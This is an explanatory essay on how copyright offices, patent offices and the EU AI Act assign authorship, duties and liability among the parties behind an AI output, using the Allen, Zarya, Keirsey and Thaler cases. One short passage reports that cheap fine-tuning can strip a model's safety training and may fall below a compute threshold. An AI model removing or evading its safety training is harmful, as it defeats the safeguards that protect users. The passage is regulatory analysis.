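# Contribution thresholds that decide who is responsible for an AI output

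## What a contribution threshold is

A contribution threshold is a rule that gives a party a right, duty or liability once its contribution to an AI system or output passes a stated level. Copyright offices, patent offices, market regulators and courts all apply such rules, and most did so long before anyone used AI. AI adds more contributors because firms build AI products on one another's work, so lawyers now have to apply tests meant for two co-writers, or for a workshop that rebuilds machines, to parties who may never have met.

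For example, an analyst at a consultancy writes a 5,000-word market report on refrigerated warehouses with a drafting tool that her employer pays for. The software firm that sells the tool licensed its language model from a large AI laboratory and trained it further on industry reports and trade journals. The analyst types instructions, throws away two drafts, reorders the sections and writes the conclusion herself, about 1,000 words. The laboratory supplied the ability to write and most of the general knowledge. The software firm supplied the trade vocabulary and the tool's habit of closing each section with a price forecast. The analyst supplied the question, the selection and the argument of the last pages. Without any one of these contributors, the report would either not exist or be recognisably different.

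### How each party shaped the text

The laboratory's work came first. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) each time the network predicts badly. This produces a base model that someone else can modify or build on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

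The usual yardstick for that effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or modify a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, accepts two ways of estimating it in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and sit inside many systems. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. Or, for many large language models, it can use an approximation:

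C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model processes in training. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to run a token through the network and four more to work out the corrections. If the laboratory's model has 40 billion weights and processed 10 trillion tokens, its training took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This measures only machine work. The Commission leaves out, for instance, experiments that improved a model only through what the engineers learned from them.

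Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data than the original training. It moves the weights themselves, so it can alter any answer the model gives afterwards. If the software firm's reports and journals came to 5 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.05% of the laboratory's figure. (The number of weights cancels out, so the percentage is just the ratio of the two piles of text.)

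Small figures like this are normal, but a contribution that uses little compute can have a large effect. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis by Davidson and colleagues in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Most of the improvement techniques in that analysis, including fine-tuning, raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The paper also collects experiments in which cheap fine-tuning undid a model's safety training, in one case by accident and with harmless data.

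The analyst changed no weights, and the prompts she typed affected only the text in front of her. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) sorted the parts of a language-model product by whether they consist of trained parameters. Weights fall inside the model, including the small add-on sets that some fine-tuning methods produce. Prompts, standing instructions from the tool's maker and databases that the tool searches while answering fall outside it.

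Prompts matter even though they are outside the model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture, some with an older image generator and some with a newer one. People using the newer one got closer. The researchers then ran prompts written for the older generator on the newer one, and this produced 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts once they saw what the newer generator could do. This split is unusually clean, but it still depends on the order of the steps. If the researchers had instead run the new prompts on the old generator, the percentages could have been different, because some of the gain may exist only when a good prompt is used with a good model.

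Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so no one is responsible for part of the result. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in outputs to this randomness.

### Who is who along the chain

Four roles recur. The base developer trains the original model, the downstream modifier changes it, the deployer uses the product in a business, and the user types the prompt. The EU's 2024 AI Act uses its own terms. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in professional activity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act separates providers of models from providers of the systems that contain them.

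| Role | In the warehouse report | Label under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | The laboratory | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Downstream modifier | The software firm | Provider of the system it sells; also provider of a model if its changes are large enough |
| Deployer | The consultancy | Deployer |
| User | The analyst | None of her own, since she works under the consultancy's authority |

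Someone who used the same tool at home for private purposes would not be a deployer. One company can also hold several roles, as a laboratory does when it sells its own chatbot. The meaning of "deployer" varies too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses it for the firm that adapts a model for a particular use, which would make the software firm a deployer. It also points out that no single entity controls the whole chain.

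Even with the Act's definitions, it can be hard to tell from the facts who the provider and deployer are. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 recorded AI incidents and had two AI models independently label the provider and the deployer in a tenth of them. The models' agreement was 0.86–0.92 for providers but only 0.66–0.84 for deployers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One public database had listed both Meta and the hackers who exploited a Meta system as that system's deployers.

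### Three things called responsibility

"Who is responsible for the report?" can be a question about credit or ownership, regulatory duties, or liability. Credit and ownership concern who may sign the report, sell it, or stop others from copying it. Regulatory duties are the documenting, testing and certifying that a party must do before any harm occurs. Liability concerns who pays after someone gets hurt. The same contribution can count differently for each.

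The analyst used almost no computing power and typed only a fifth of the words, but her contribution matters most for US copyright because the protected expression has to come from a person. Her prompting does not give her a provider's duties under the AI Act. It might not affect liability at all, though it might be nearly decisive if she had prompted the tool to invent a scandal about a rival warehouse.

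The laboratory's position is nearly the opposite. It is unlikely to want a byline, but as the provider of a general-purpose model it has duties whether or not a warehouse report goes wrong. The duties listed in the European Commission's *General FAQ* include technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The laboratory may also be liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, to makers of defective components and software.

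Suppose the report gives a wrong safety limit for ammonia, a common refrigerant, and a warehouse worker relies on it and is injured. If the wrong figure came from an outdated manual in the software firm's fine-tuning data, the firm's contribution seems to be the one that mattered, even though it was only 0.05% of the compute.

In cases like this one, a party's contribution does not match its control. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that recording a company as owner of a deployed system does not by itself make the company responsible for layers it cannot control. By contrast, *Regulating AI Agents* describes how software providers have sometimes pushed risk management onto end users who had little practical means of doing it.

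### The four parts of a threshold

Every threshold has four parts: what is counted, the baseline for comparison, the cut-off, and the consequence of crossing it. The European Commission's rule for modified general-purpose models has all four in plain sight. Regulators count the training compute that went into the modification. The baseline is the training compute of the original model. The cut-off is one third. A downstream modifier who goes over it becomes the provider of the modified model. (The Commission calls this criterion indicative, and its guidelines do not bind courts.)

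Most of the argument is about the first part. The four common candidates are expression, compute, change in risk and causal role, and each measures contributions to the warehouse report differently. The laboratory contributed more than 99.9% of the compute. If expression means words typed, the analyst contributed 20% and the AI produced the other 80%, with no obvious way to divide that share between the laboratory and the software firm. Change in risk depends on what the fine-tuning made more dangerous, and causal role depends on where the ammonia figure came from.

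The baseline in the Commission's rule is the original model's compute. A third of that is a quarter of the combined total, so reading the rule as "a third of the finished model" sets the threshold too high. Some products have no baseline. A high-risk AI system, one that serves listed sensitive purposes such as hiring, goes through a conformity assessment before sale to check that it meets the legal requirements. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, treats that first assessment as the reference point for judging later changes. A general-purpose chat assistant never went through one, so Schnurr concludes that the same before-and-after comparison does not carry over to it directly.

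Crossing a contribution threshold can have all-or-nothing or limited consequences. The Commission chose a middle course for modified models, making the modifier a provider but limiting its documentation and copyright duties to the modification and the data used for it.

### "Substantial", "majority" and a fixed fraction

The same shares can make none, two or all three of the parties responsible, depending on the threshold. Suppose everyone agreed on a single measure, and it gave the laboratory 45% of the warehouse report, the software firm 35% and the analyst 20%. Under a majority test, where a party must hold more than half, nobody is responsible. Under a fixed threshold of one third, the laboratory and the software firm both are. A "substantial" test sets no number, and a judge could well decide that all three contributions qualify, because the analyst's 20% contains the report's conclusions.

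If the laboratory buys the software firm, the merged company holds 80% and passes the majority test, although the report is unchanged. If the software firm instead splits its fine-tuning equally between two independent contractors, each holds 17.5%, which is less than a third.

A numerical threshold lets a firm work out beforehand which side of the line it falls on, but it can miss important changes that the number doesn't measure. Someone who strips the safety training out of a model with a few hours of fine-tuning may use far less than 1% of the original compute, well below a one-third threshold. A word like "substantial" could cover that person, but nobody can be sure whether it does until a regulator or a court decides.

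### Older rules of the same kind

Joint authorship is probably the closest ancestor of contribution thresholds. In US copyright law, two people are joint authors when they intend to merge their contributions into a single work, and in *Childress v. Taylor* (1991) the federal appeals court in New York required that each contribution be copyrightable on its own. Joint authors own the work in equal shares, however much each contributed, unless they agree otherwise. English courts can set unequal shares. In 2021 a judge in London held that the opera singer Julia Kogan was a joint author of the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins* and set her share at 20%.

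The idea that changing a product can make it a new product, with a new maker, comes from product-safety law. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. The Commission relied on that passage when it explained why only some fine-tuning should turn a modifier into a provider. The AI Act's term for changes to high-risk systems, "substantial modification", is a related concept.

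The percentages come from accident law. In most American states, juries assign each party a percentage of the fault. In many of those states, an injured person who is more than half at fault recovers nothing, and in some of them the same is true of a person who is exactly half at fault.

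## An AI image refused US copyright registration

Copyright law doesn't assign percentages of authorship the way a jury assigns percentages of fault for an accident. To register a work made partly with AI in the United States, an applicant has to separate the parts a person made from the parts AI generated. The most closely argued example is a picture that won a prize at a state fair.

In 2022 Jason Allen won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a scene of robed figures in a baroque hall. He had made it with Midjourney, a service that turns written descriptions into images. *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief the U.S. Copyright Office filed after Allen sued it, describes how he worked. He entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four images each time, about 2,500 in all, and he could pick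 one and ask for variations on it. Once he had an image he liked, he enlarged it with Midjourney's upscaler, fixed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

Allen applied to register the finished picture in September 2022, naming himself as sole author and not mentioning AI. The Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney and asked for his prompts. Allen refused to hand them over, saying this might be like "explaining a magic trick", and described only the kinds of things they covered, such as subject, tone, colour, composition and era. The examiner compared the raw Midjourney image with the finished one, agreed that Allen had "added new creative authorship", and offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the rest by stating on the form that his claim did not cover it.

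Allen declined, and the Office refused the application. He twice asked it to reconsider, and it refused both times. The final refusal came in September 2023 from its Review Board, the last stage of appeal inside the agency.

It is not quite clear how close Allen came to a limited registration. The Office states in its brief that it would have issued a certificate if he had agreed to the disclaimer, but the Review Board had said only that he could file a new application and explain why his edits were creative enough.

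American authors have copyright from the moment they create a work, whether or not they register it. But they can't sue an infringer until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to, and courts presume that a promptly registered copyright is valid.

### Where the Colorado case stands

Allen sued in the federal court in Colorado in September 2024. In *Plaintiff’s Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, Allen (2024) asked the court to declare that the picture can be registered. The case is called *Allen v. Perlmutter* after Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Office as Register of Copyrights. Each side has asked for judgment without a trial.

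The court does not appear to have ruled. The law firm McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, when the law firm Faegre Drinker published the blog post *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). At the end of August, the *Allen v Perlmutter* page of the Artificial Inventor Project, a group that supports copyright and patent claims for AI-generated work, listed filings but no decision.

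The judge in Allen's suit reviews only the record the Office had, which doesn't include the 624 prompts because Allen withheld them. The judge defers to the Office on facts but decides for himself what the statute means. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back for reconsideration and cannot order a registration.

### The test in the Office's own documents

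The statute protects "original works of authorship" and does not define "author". American courts have read the word to mean a human being, partly because other provisions make little sense otherwise. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow or widower.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance*, a policy statement from March 2023, sets out the working rules. An examiner first asks whether the work is basically a person's, with the computer as an assisting instrument, or whether a machine conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship". Those elements are literary, artistic or musical expression and the selection and arrangement of material. The question comes from the Register of Copyrights' annual report for 1965, when people were beginning to submit works made with computers. The answer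 depends on how the tool works and how the applicant used it.

If a machine determined the expression in some part of the work, that part has no author and copyright does not cover it. The examiner then asks whether the person's contribution would support a claim of its own. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court required only a minimal degree of creativity. It also held that labour is no substitute for creativity, so the effort of typing 624 prompts would not be enough by itself.

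Applicants must tell the Office if a work contains AI-generated content, and must exclude from their claim any such content that is "more than de minimis", meaning more than a trivial amount. The Office sets no numerical threshold. Its examples of trivial borrowing from earlier works are brief quotes and short phrases. On the standard form, applicants describe their own contribution in one field and the AI material in another, and a line in each is enough. If they don't know how to divide them, they can write that the work contains AI-generated material and wait for an examiner to contact them. They should not list the AI or the company that supplied it as a co-author. The Review Board told Allen that the Office did not want the "precise proportions" that each tool had created.

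An applicant who doesn't disclose AI use risks losing the registration's benefits. The Office can cancel the registration, and a court can disregard it in an infringement suit if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the truth would have led to a refusal. Still, the system relies largely on applicants' honesty, as the Office handles about half a million applications a year. In Allen's case, publicity revealed the AI use.

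The machine's part and the person's part each have their own threshold, and a mixed work will often cross both. Nobody assesses whether the work as a whole is human enough. In the analyst's 5,000-word warehouse report, the 4,000 words that the tool drafted are far more than trivial, so the application would have to exclude them. Her 1,000-word conclusion easily has enough creativity, and her ordering of the sections might. A registration would cover only the conclusion and, if it qualifies, the ordering. Because she wrote the report for her job, US law would treat the consultancy as the author. If she had written 3,000 words, the same rule would have protected those 3,000.

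### Why the prompts did not count

The 2023 guidance compares a prompt to a client's instructions to a commissioned artist. If someone asks a chatbot for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, she chooses the topic and style, while the machine picks the rhymes, words and structure. After considering thousands of public comments, the U.S. Copyright Office kept this view in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), its report on which AI outputs can be copyrighted. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone give users too little control to make them authors.

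Part of the argument is ordinary copyright law, which protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. The Office relies on cases about people who told others what to make. A woman who described to programmers what her company's software should do was not an author, and neither was a builder who gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted. A man who had a printer prepare a composite from his maps was an author, because he had directed the work in detail and the printer only had to transcribe it. People can therefore delegate the execution and still be authors, as long as the delegated work is rote. A prompt can be creative enough to have copyright as a piece of writing, but that copyright doesn't cover the output.

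The rest of the argument is about how much a prompt leaves open. One example in the 2025 report, summarised in Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works*, is a prompt for a cat in a robe smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or clothing under the robe, so the system filled these in. In the Colorado brief's examples, the prompt "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy" produced four quite different rabbits, several with their ears up, one missing an ear and at least one that looked unhappy. "Celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve different pitchers. Midjourney's documentation warned users that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce an image with a cake.

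None of these prompts is Allen's, and most are very short. His may have been much more detailed, but the Office has to rely on a general claim, largely because he would not show them. It claims that a written description of a complicated image always omits important elements, and that the software supplies whatever is missing. This is probably true of any description given to anybody. Yet Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) points out that the Office also accepts that prompts might one day control the expressive elements well enough. The Office must therefore have in mind some degree of control short of specifying everything, but it has not said what degree.

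Allen's strongest evidence is the number of attempts he made, but the Office counts it against him, reasoning that he would not have needed hundreds of prompts if they had controlled the image. The Office's 2025 report compares resubmitting a prompt to "re-rolling" dice, in a passage that the National Law Review reproduces, and concludes that the user ends up accepting the system's interpretation. The Office had reasoned the same way about an earlier Midjourney work, whose creator went through hundreds of iterations for some pictures.

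The number of attempts is only partly convincing as evidence that Allen lacked control, since a painter may make hundreds of studies and still control her brush. It is more convincing that the Office found no sign that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th, and that each time he could only take the whole image or reject it. Allen himself was learning between attempts, as the people in Jahani and colleagues' experiment did when they adapted their prompts. The Office doesn't deny that prompts influence the result, only that this kind of influence amounts to authorship.

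### What does count

A person can get copyright in an AI-assisted work if her own expression survives in the output. In the 2025 report's example, someone uploads a hand-drawn sketch and asks for it to look like a photograph. The output keeps the drawing's original features, so the artist's copyright covers those features but not the realistic textures or lighting that the software added. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* counts this as the report's main new point. Presumably, a novelist who pastes in a rough chapter and asks for a polish also keeps copyright in whatever is still recognisably hers.

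A person who uses AI may also have copyright in her creative selection and arrangement of the material. This kind of authorship is older than AI. For example, the editor of an anthology may have copyright in her choice and ordering of the poems even if she owns none of them.

An artist can also claim copyright in her changes to an AI output if those changes are creative enough by themselves. Photoshop edits can qualify, but the Office analyses edits made with Photoshop's AI features in the same way as any other AI output. Allen touched up his image after generating it, but the finished picture was nearly identical to the raw image in its subjects, poses, composition and lighting, so even a successful claim to the edits would have given him little protection.

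TheTMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office* quotes an example in which a film with AI-generated special effects or background art has copyright as a film, even if the effects or art have none separately.

Inpainting falls between prompting and editing. A user marks one area of an image and types what should appear there, and the rest stays the same. The Copyright Office accepted in 2025 that tools like this can let a user control where individual elements go, but said that whether the result can be copyrighted depends on the facts of each case.

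### Splitting a work instead of weighing it

*Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova, who wrote the text and generated the pictures with Midjourney. The US Copyright Office registered it, then reopened the file after learning about the AI. Kashtanova had used "hundreds or thousands" of prompts, but the Office attributed the long process to the user's inability to predict what Midjourney would produce, according to Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images*. In February 2023 the Office replaced the registration with a narrower one that covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected and arranged the pictures with the text on each page, but not the individual images. Kashtanova's own edits to the images could also be protected if they were creative enough.

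Without Kashtanova's permission, a stranger may print one of the comic's Midjourney pictures on a T-shirt but may not reprint the book. The Office asked who had produced each type of material in the comic, and did not measure how much of the comic each type took up. A rule that required a majority of human material might well have left Kashtanova with no protection, because most of a comic's surface is pictures.

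*A Single Piece of American Cheese* goes further because Kent Keirsey, head of the image-software company Invoke, drew none of it. He generated a starting picture of a woman's face, then used inpainting to replace about 35 regions, choosing among the results each time. The Copyright Office first refused to register the work. In January 2025, after he submitted a time-lapse video of the process, it registered the work for the selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material.

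Keirsey has a registration for an image that consists entirely of AI-generated fragments, while Allen has none for *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which contains some work done by hand. The Office therefore does not go by the human share of the pixels, which was higher in Allen's image.

Keirsey's choices among 35 sets of small results counted towards copyright, but Allen's choice among 2,500 whole images did not. The usual explanation is that an arrangement needs at least two things to arrange. Keirsey decided where each fragment went and how it fitted with its neighbours, and those relations are visible in the picture. Allen chose one image whose parts were already arranged. This seems to me a real but small difference, since Keirsey did not draw the fragments or decide their details either. His protection is therefore thin, so copying the whole picture probably infringes, but copying a single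 fragment probably does not. No court has tested the registration.

Works with this kind of split protection are now common. In January 2025, the Office said it had registered hundreds of works with AI-generated material, and a year later it said thousands.

### When nobody claims a human contribution

*A Recent Entrance to Paradise* is at the bottom of the scale. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register this image with the US Copyright Office and named the Creativity Machine, a program he had built, as its author. He described the work as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine". The Office refused. A federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, as did the federal appeals court in Washington in March 2025. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thaler (2025) then asked the Supreme Court whether a work can have copyright without a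 direct, traditional authorial contribution by a person. On 2 March 2026 the Court declined to hear the case, which leaves the appeals court's ruling in place without endorsing it.

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* covers only applicants who say that no person contributed anything, and hardly any applicant who wants a copyright has a reason to say that. Thaler also argued on appeal that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the judges would not consider this because he had told the Copyright Office something different. They noted that the law requires a human author but does not bar copyright in works that people make with the help of AI. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* describes works with some human contribution as the gap that Allen's case will address.

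### Is a prompter like a photographer?

Allen relies mainly on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which a printing company had copied Napoleon Sarony's photographic portrait of Oscar Wilde and argued that a photograph could have no author because a machine makes it. The Supreme Court disagreed because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted, and the picture embodied those decisions. Allen says that he too chose a scene, a tone and a style, and refined his idea hundreds of times with a machine that carried it out. He adds that nobody could call the result ordinary, since it "literally won a state art competition" (motion quoted in IPWatchdog, *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work*, 2025).

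The Office's objection is about whose creativity the picture shows. It does not dispute that the picture is creative, and it accepts that an author may use a machine and need not make the work by hand. Sarony arranged the draperies that appear in his photograph, whereas Allen, going by his own description, named categories such as "composition" and "style/era" and never claimed to have specified the number of figures, the dresses or where the light came from.

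Copyright in a photograph also covers only the elements the photographer created, the same distinction the Copyright Office drew in *Zarya*. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), a photographer had photographed a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders outside a church. The court held that the photographer's copyright did not extend to the pose, the clothes or the church, because he had not created them.

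Allen also argues that he adopted Midjourney's accidents as his own. He relies on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, a 1951 case about engravings, in which the court remarked that if a clap of thunder makes a copyist's hand jump, he may adopt the accidental result as his own. The Office replies that the remark was not part of the decision, and that it concerns a slip of one's own hand, not expression that came from somewhere else. Allen concedes that picking a shell off a beach may not make a person its owner. The same dispute comes up over Jackson Pollock, who dripped and flung paint and could not have predicted every splash. An article in the National Law Review objects that many artists work as Allen did, incorporating random events into their pictures. The 2025 report answers that Pollock still chose the colours, the layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with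 his own body.

I find the Office's distinction sound for the facts in its file, but it has weaknesses. A tourist who photographs a cathedral with her phone gets a copyright, if a narrow one, in the angle, the framing and the moment. Most people would say that she contributed less than Allen did. The distinction is consistent, because she fixed those features herself and he fixed few or none, but it means that a second's work earns a copyright and weeks of work do not. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025), calls the Office's conclusion on prompts "too broadly stated".

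Unpredictability is a weaker reason to refuse registration than the Office sometimes suggests. The U.S. Copyright Office notes in its 2025 report that a Midjourney user can set a "seed", the number from which the system starts generating, and get nearly identical images every time from the same prompt. The user still isn't the source of details such as the rabbit's ears, and what matters is who decided those details. In the Colorado case, the Office says that randomness is not itself a bar and only shows how much of the expression the software supplied.

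How much control a user has over an image depends on the tool. In a footnote to its brief, the Office sets aside image models released since early 2025, which let people revise a picture step by step in plain English. With one of those, Allen might have told the software to move the left-hand figure back, turn her dress green and keep everything else, with each instruction building on the last. Under the 2023 guidance, the AI still determines how to make the revisions a user requests. That position gets harder to defend as requests get narrower, because a request for a green dress in a fixed place leaves the AI little to determine. A win for the Office in Colorado would settle the question only for the way Allen worked in 2022.

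### Courts abroad on similar prompts

The Beijing Internet Court considered much the same activity in November 2023 and reached the opposite result. In *Li v. Liu*, Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, which he posted online. Liu, a blogger, used it to illustrate a poem, without Li's watermark. To decide whether Li held a copyright, the court examined how he had made the picture: the terms he typed for the woman's looks, the light and the style, a list of things to exclude, the technical settings, and the adjustments he made after seeing the first result. It held that these choices reflected his aesthetic judgement and made him the author, and he won 500 yuan, about $70. The court also held that the model's developers were not the authors, because they had made a tool and had taken no part in making this picture.

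Chinese law also requires a human author, so the two countries disagree about whether prompting counts as authorship. The Copyright Office concludes from the variety of images a generator can produce that the machine supplies the expression. But the Beijing court reasoned that different people entering their own prompts and settings will get different pictures, and took this as a sign that the result was personal to Li.

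Later Chinese judgments have been less favourable to claimants, mostly because of weak evidence. A designer who had used Midjourney to make pictures of a translucent, butterfly-shaped children's chair sued a company that sold similar chairs. The court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, rejected her claim because her prompts were fairly simple and she could neither reproduce the images nor provide records of how she had made them. In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself publicised a refusal over a picture of a cat-themed crystal pendant. The claimant had kept no record of the original process, and the court would not accept a reconstruction made afterwards. Anyone who claims copyright in an AI image in China now has to be able to show the prompts, selection and changes that went into it.

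The US and Chinese systems have moved closer in how they treat evidence of a person's creative process. Keirsey got his US registration after he submitted a video of himself at work, and Allen would have had trouble in Beijing too because he kept his prompts secret.

European courts have so far mostly refused copyright protection for AI-generated images. EU law protects an author's own intellectual creation, which requires free and creative choices that show in the work. In October 2023 the Municipal Court in Prague rejected a claim over an image of two people signing a contract, which the claimant had generated with OpenAI's DALL·E. His only evidence that he had written the prompt was his own statement, and the court added that the image was not a person's creative work anyway. In February 2026 the Munich Local Court refused protection for three logos that a claimant had generated with AI.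 It accepted that prompting could in principle lead to a protected work if the person's creative choices dominated the result, but found that they did not dominate these logos. "Dominated" sounds more like a comparison of shares than anything in the American documents, but the court did not give a number. An Italian statute passed in 2025 protects works that people create with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work.

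Most of these rulings come from lower courts, and none of them binds a judge in another country. For now, a user who kept good records of a prompting session could get a copyright in Beijing, but the same session would probably not earn one in Munich or Washington.

### Nobody owns it, but somebody may answer for it

If the Office is right, no one holds copyright in the Midjourney image inside *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, and anyone may copy it. Allen is not its author, and neither is Midjourney, because a company's copyright also requires a human author.

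The refusal doesn't determine who is responsible for what the picture contains. Registration requires a person to have supplied the expression, and the only consequence of having no such person is that there is no copyright in the picture. Liability for copying or publishing has separate rules, which don't require the defendant to be an author. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September, over what its users can generate, as Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* reports. The film company Alcon Entertainment sued Tesla over an AI-generated image that Elon Musk showed at a company event. According to Mondaq's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc*, the court read Alcon's complaint as covering both the showing of the image and the copying of *Blade Runner 2049* to make it. Tesla probably could not have registered a copyright in that image,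 but this gave it no defence to either claim.

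## An invention made with AI

Stephen Thaler, who tried to register a picture as the work of his Creativity Machine, made the same argument about inventions. He named DABUS, an AI system, as the inventor in two US patent applications. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused to accept this in 2020. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor. The court said it was not deciding whether people can patent what they invent with AI's help.

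A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. It ends with numbered claims, each defining something the owner controls. The application must name everyone who helped conceive the subject of at least one claim. Inventors often sign their rights over to an employer, but a company can't be an inventor. If no person invented the thing in a claim, nobody can patent it.

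### The threshold of February 2024

On President Biden's order, the USPTO addressed the question in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). The guidance set a contribution threshold requiring at least one person to have contributed significantly to each claim. A team could divide the claims among its members, but an engineer working alone with a model had to meet the threshold for every claim. Applicants had to cancel or amend any claim that no person had contributed to significantly.

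To decide what was significant, the USPTO borrowed the Pannu factors, which courts use to decide whether someone is a joint inventor. They come from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about an artificial lens for the eye. Each joint inventor must:

1. contribute in some significant manner to the conception of the invention or to its reduction to practice, which means making it work;
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality, measured against the full invention;
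3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

An inventor must meet every factor. Reduction to practice counts for less than the first factor suggests, because building what someone else thought of does not make the builder an inventor. Courts mention it because, in unpredictable fields such as chemistry, a scientist may have no definite idea of a compound until an experiment succeeds. A researcher who tested a molecule proposed by an AI model could therefore qualify as an inventor in some cases.

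The factors set no minimum percentage of contribution, and joint inventors may contribute very different amounts. The USPTO also did not discount a person's contribution because of the AI's. It acknowledged that an AI system might do things that would count as inventing if a human did them, but a person who contributed significantly could still get the patent.

Someone who only gave an AI system a problem would probably not qualify as an inventor, but someone who built a prompt around a specific problem to draw out a particular solution might. This standard was more generous than the Copyright Office's position that prompts alone do not make a user an author.

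A person who designed or trained an AI system to get a particular solution to a specific problem could also be an inventor of what it produced, but merely owning or overseeing the system was not enough. The maker of a general-purpose model would rarely have had a particular solution in mind. The USPTO relied on a 2020 ruling about a cancer treatment, in which the Federal Circuit counted two scientists as joint inventors because they had made the discoveries behind the treatment, although they had not thought of the treatment itself. Joint inventorship could matter a great deal for ownership, since each joint inventor presumptively owns an undivided interest in the whole patent, even after contributing to only one claim.

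### A transaxle for a toy car

Kim, Kumar and Sked (2024), in *Inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, a slide presentation for the USPTO, worked through an example about a transaxle, which combines a vehicle's gearbox and axle. Ruth and Morgan, engineers at a toy company, ask an AI system called Puerto5 for an original transaxle design for a model car. It returns a schematic. They agree that the design should work and develop it further, and the company drafts three claims.

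| Claim | What Puerto5 supplied | What the engineers supplied | Result under the 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A casing in two separable parts, with a removable transmission fastened inside | The whole design | A prompt that restated the problem, and a review of the answer | No human inventor |
| 2. The same transaxle with a steel casing | The whole design | Building it exactly to the schematic, and choosing steel | No human inventor |
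| 3. A long casing that splits horizontally in its upper third, with a clip fastener | An alternative design with a horizontal split | Experiments that led to a new arrangement, and Morgan's design for the clip | Ruth and Morgan are joint inventors |

Claim 1 fails the first factor because recognising a problem and approving a solution are not part of conceiving the solution. The choice of steel in claim 2 is insignificant in quality because steel is a common material for such parts. Claim 3 satisfies all three factors, although the horizontal split came from Puerto5.

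The company loses claim 1, the one it would most like to have, which covers a great many transaxles with two-part casings. A competitor could probably avoid claim 3 by using screws instead of a clip. The threshold therefore had some effect on an applicant who reported honestly how the work was done, by limiting the patent to designs that people had substantially shaped.

### Why the Office withdrew it

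On 28 November 2025 the USPTO's new director, John Squires, rescinded all of this in the *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). According to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025), the agency presented the revision as carrying out a January 2025 executive order that required agencies to review the previous administration's AI policies. The case law had not changed, and the patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) attributed the revision to the change of administration.

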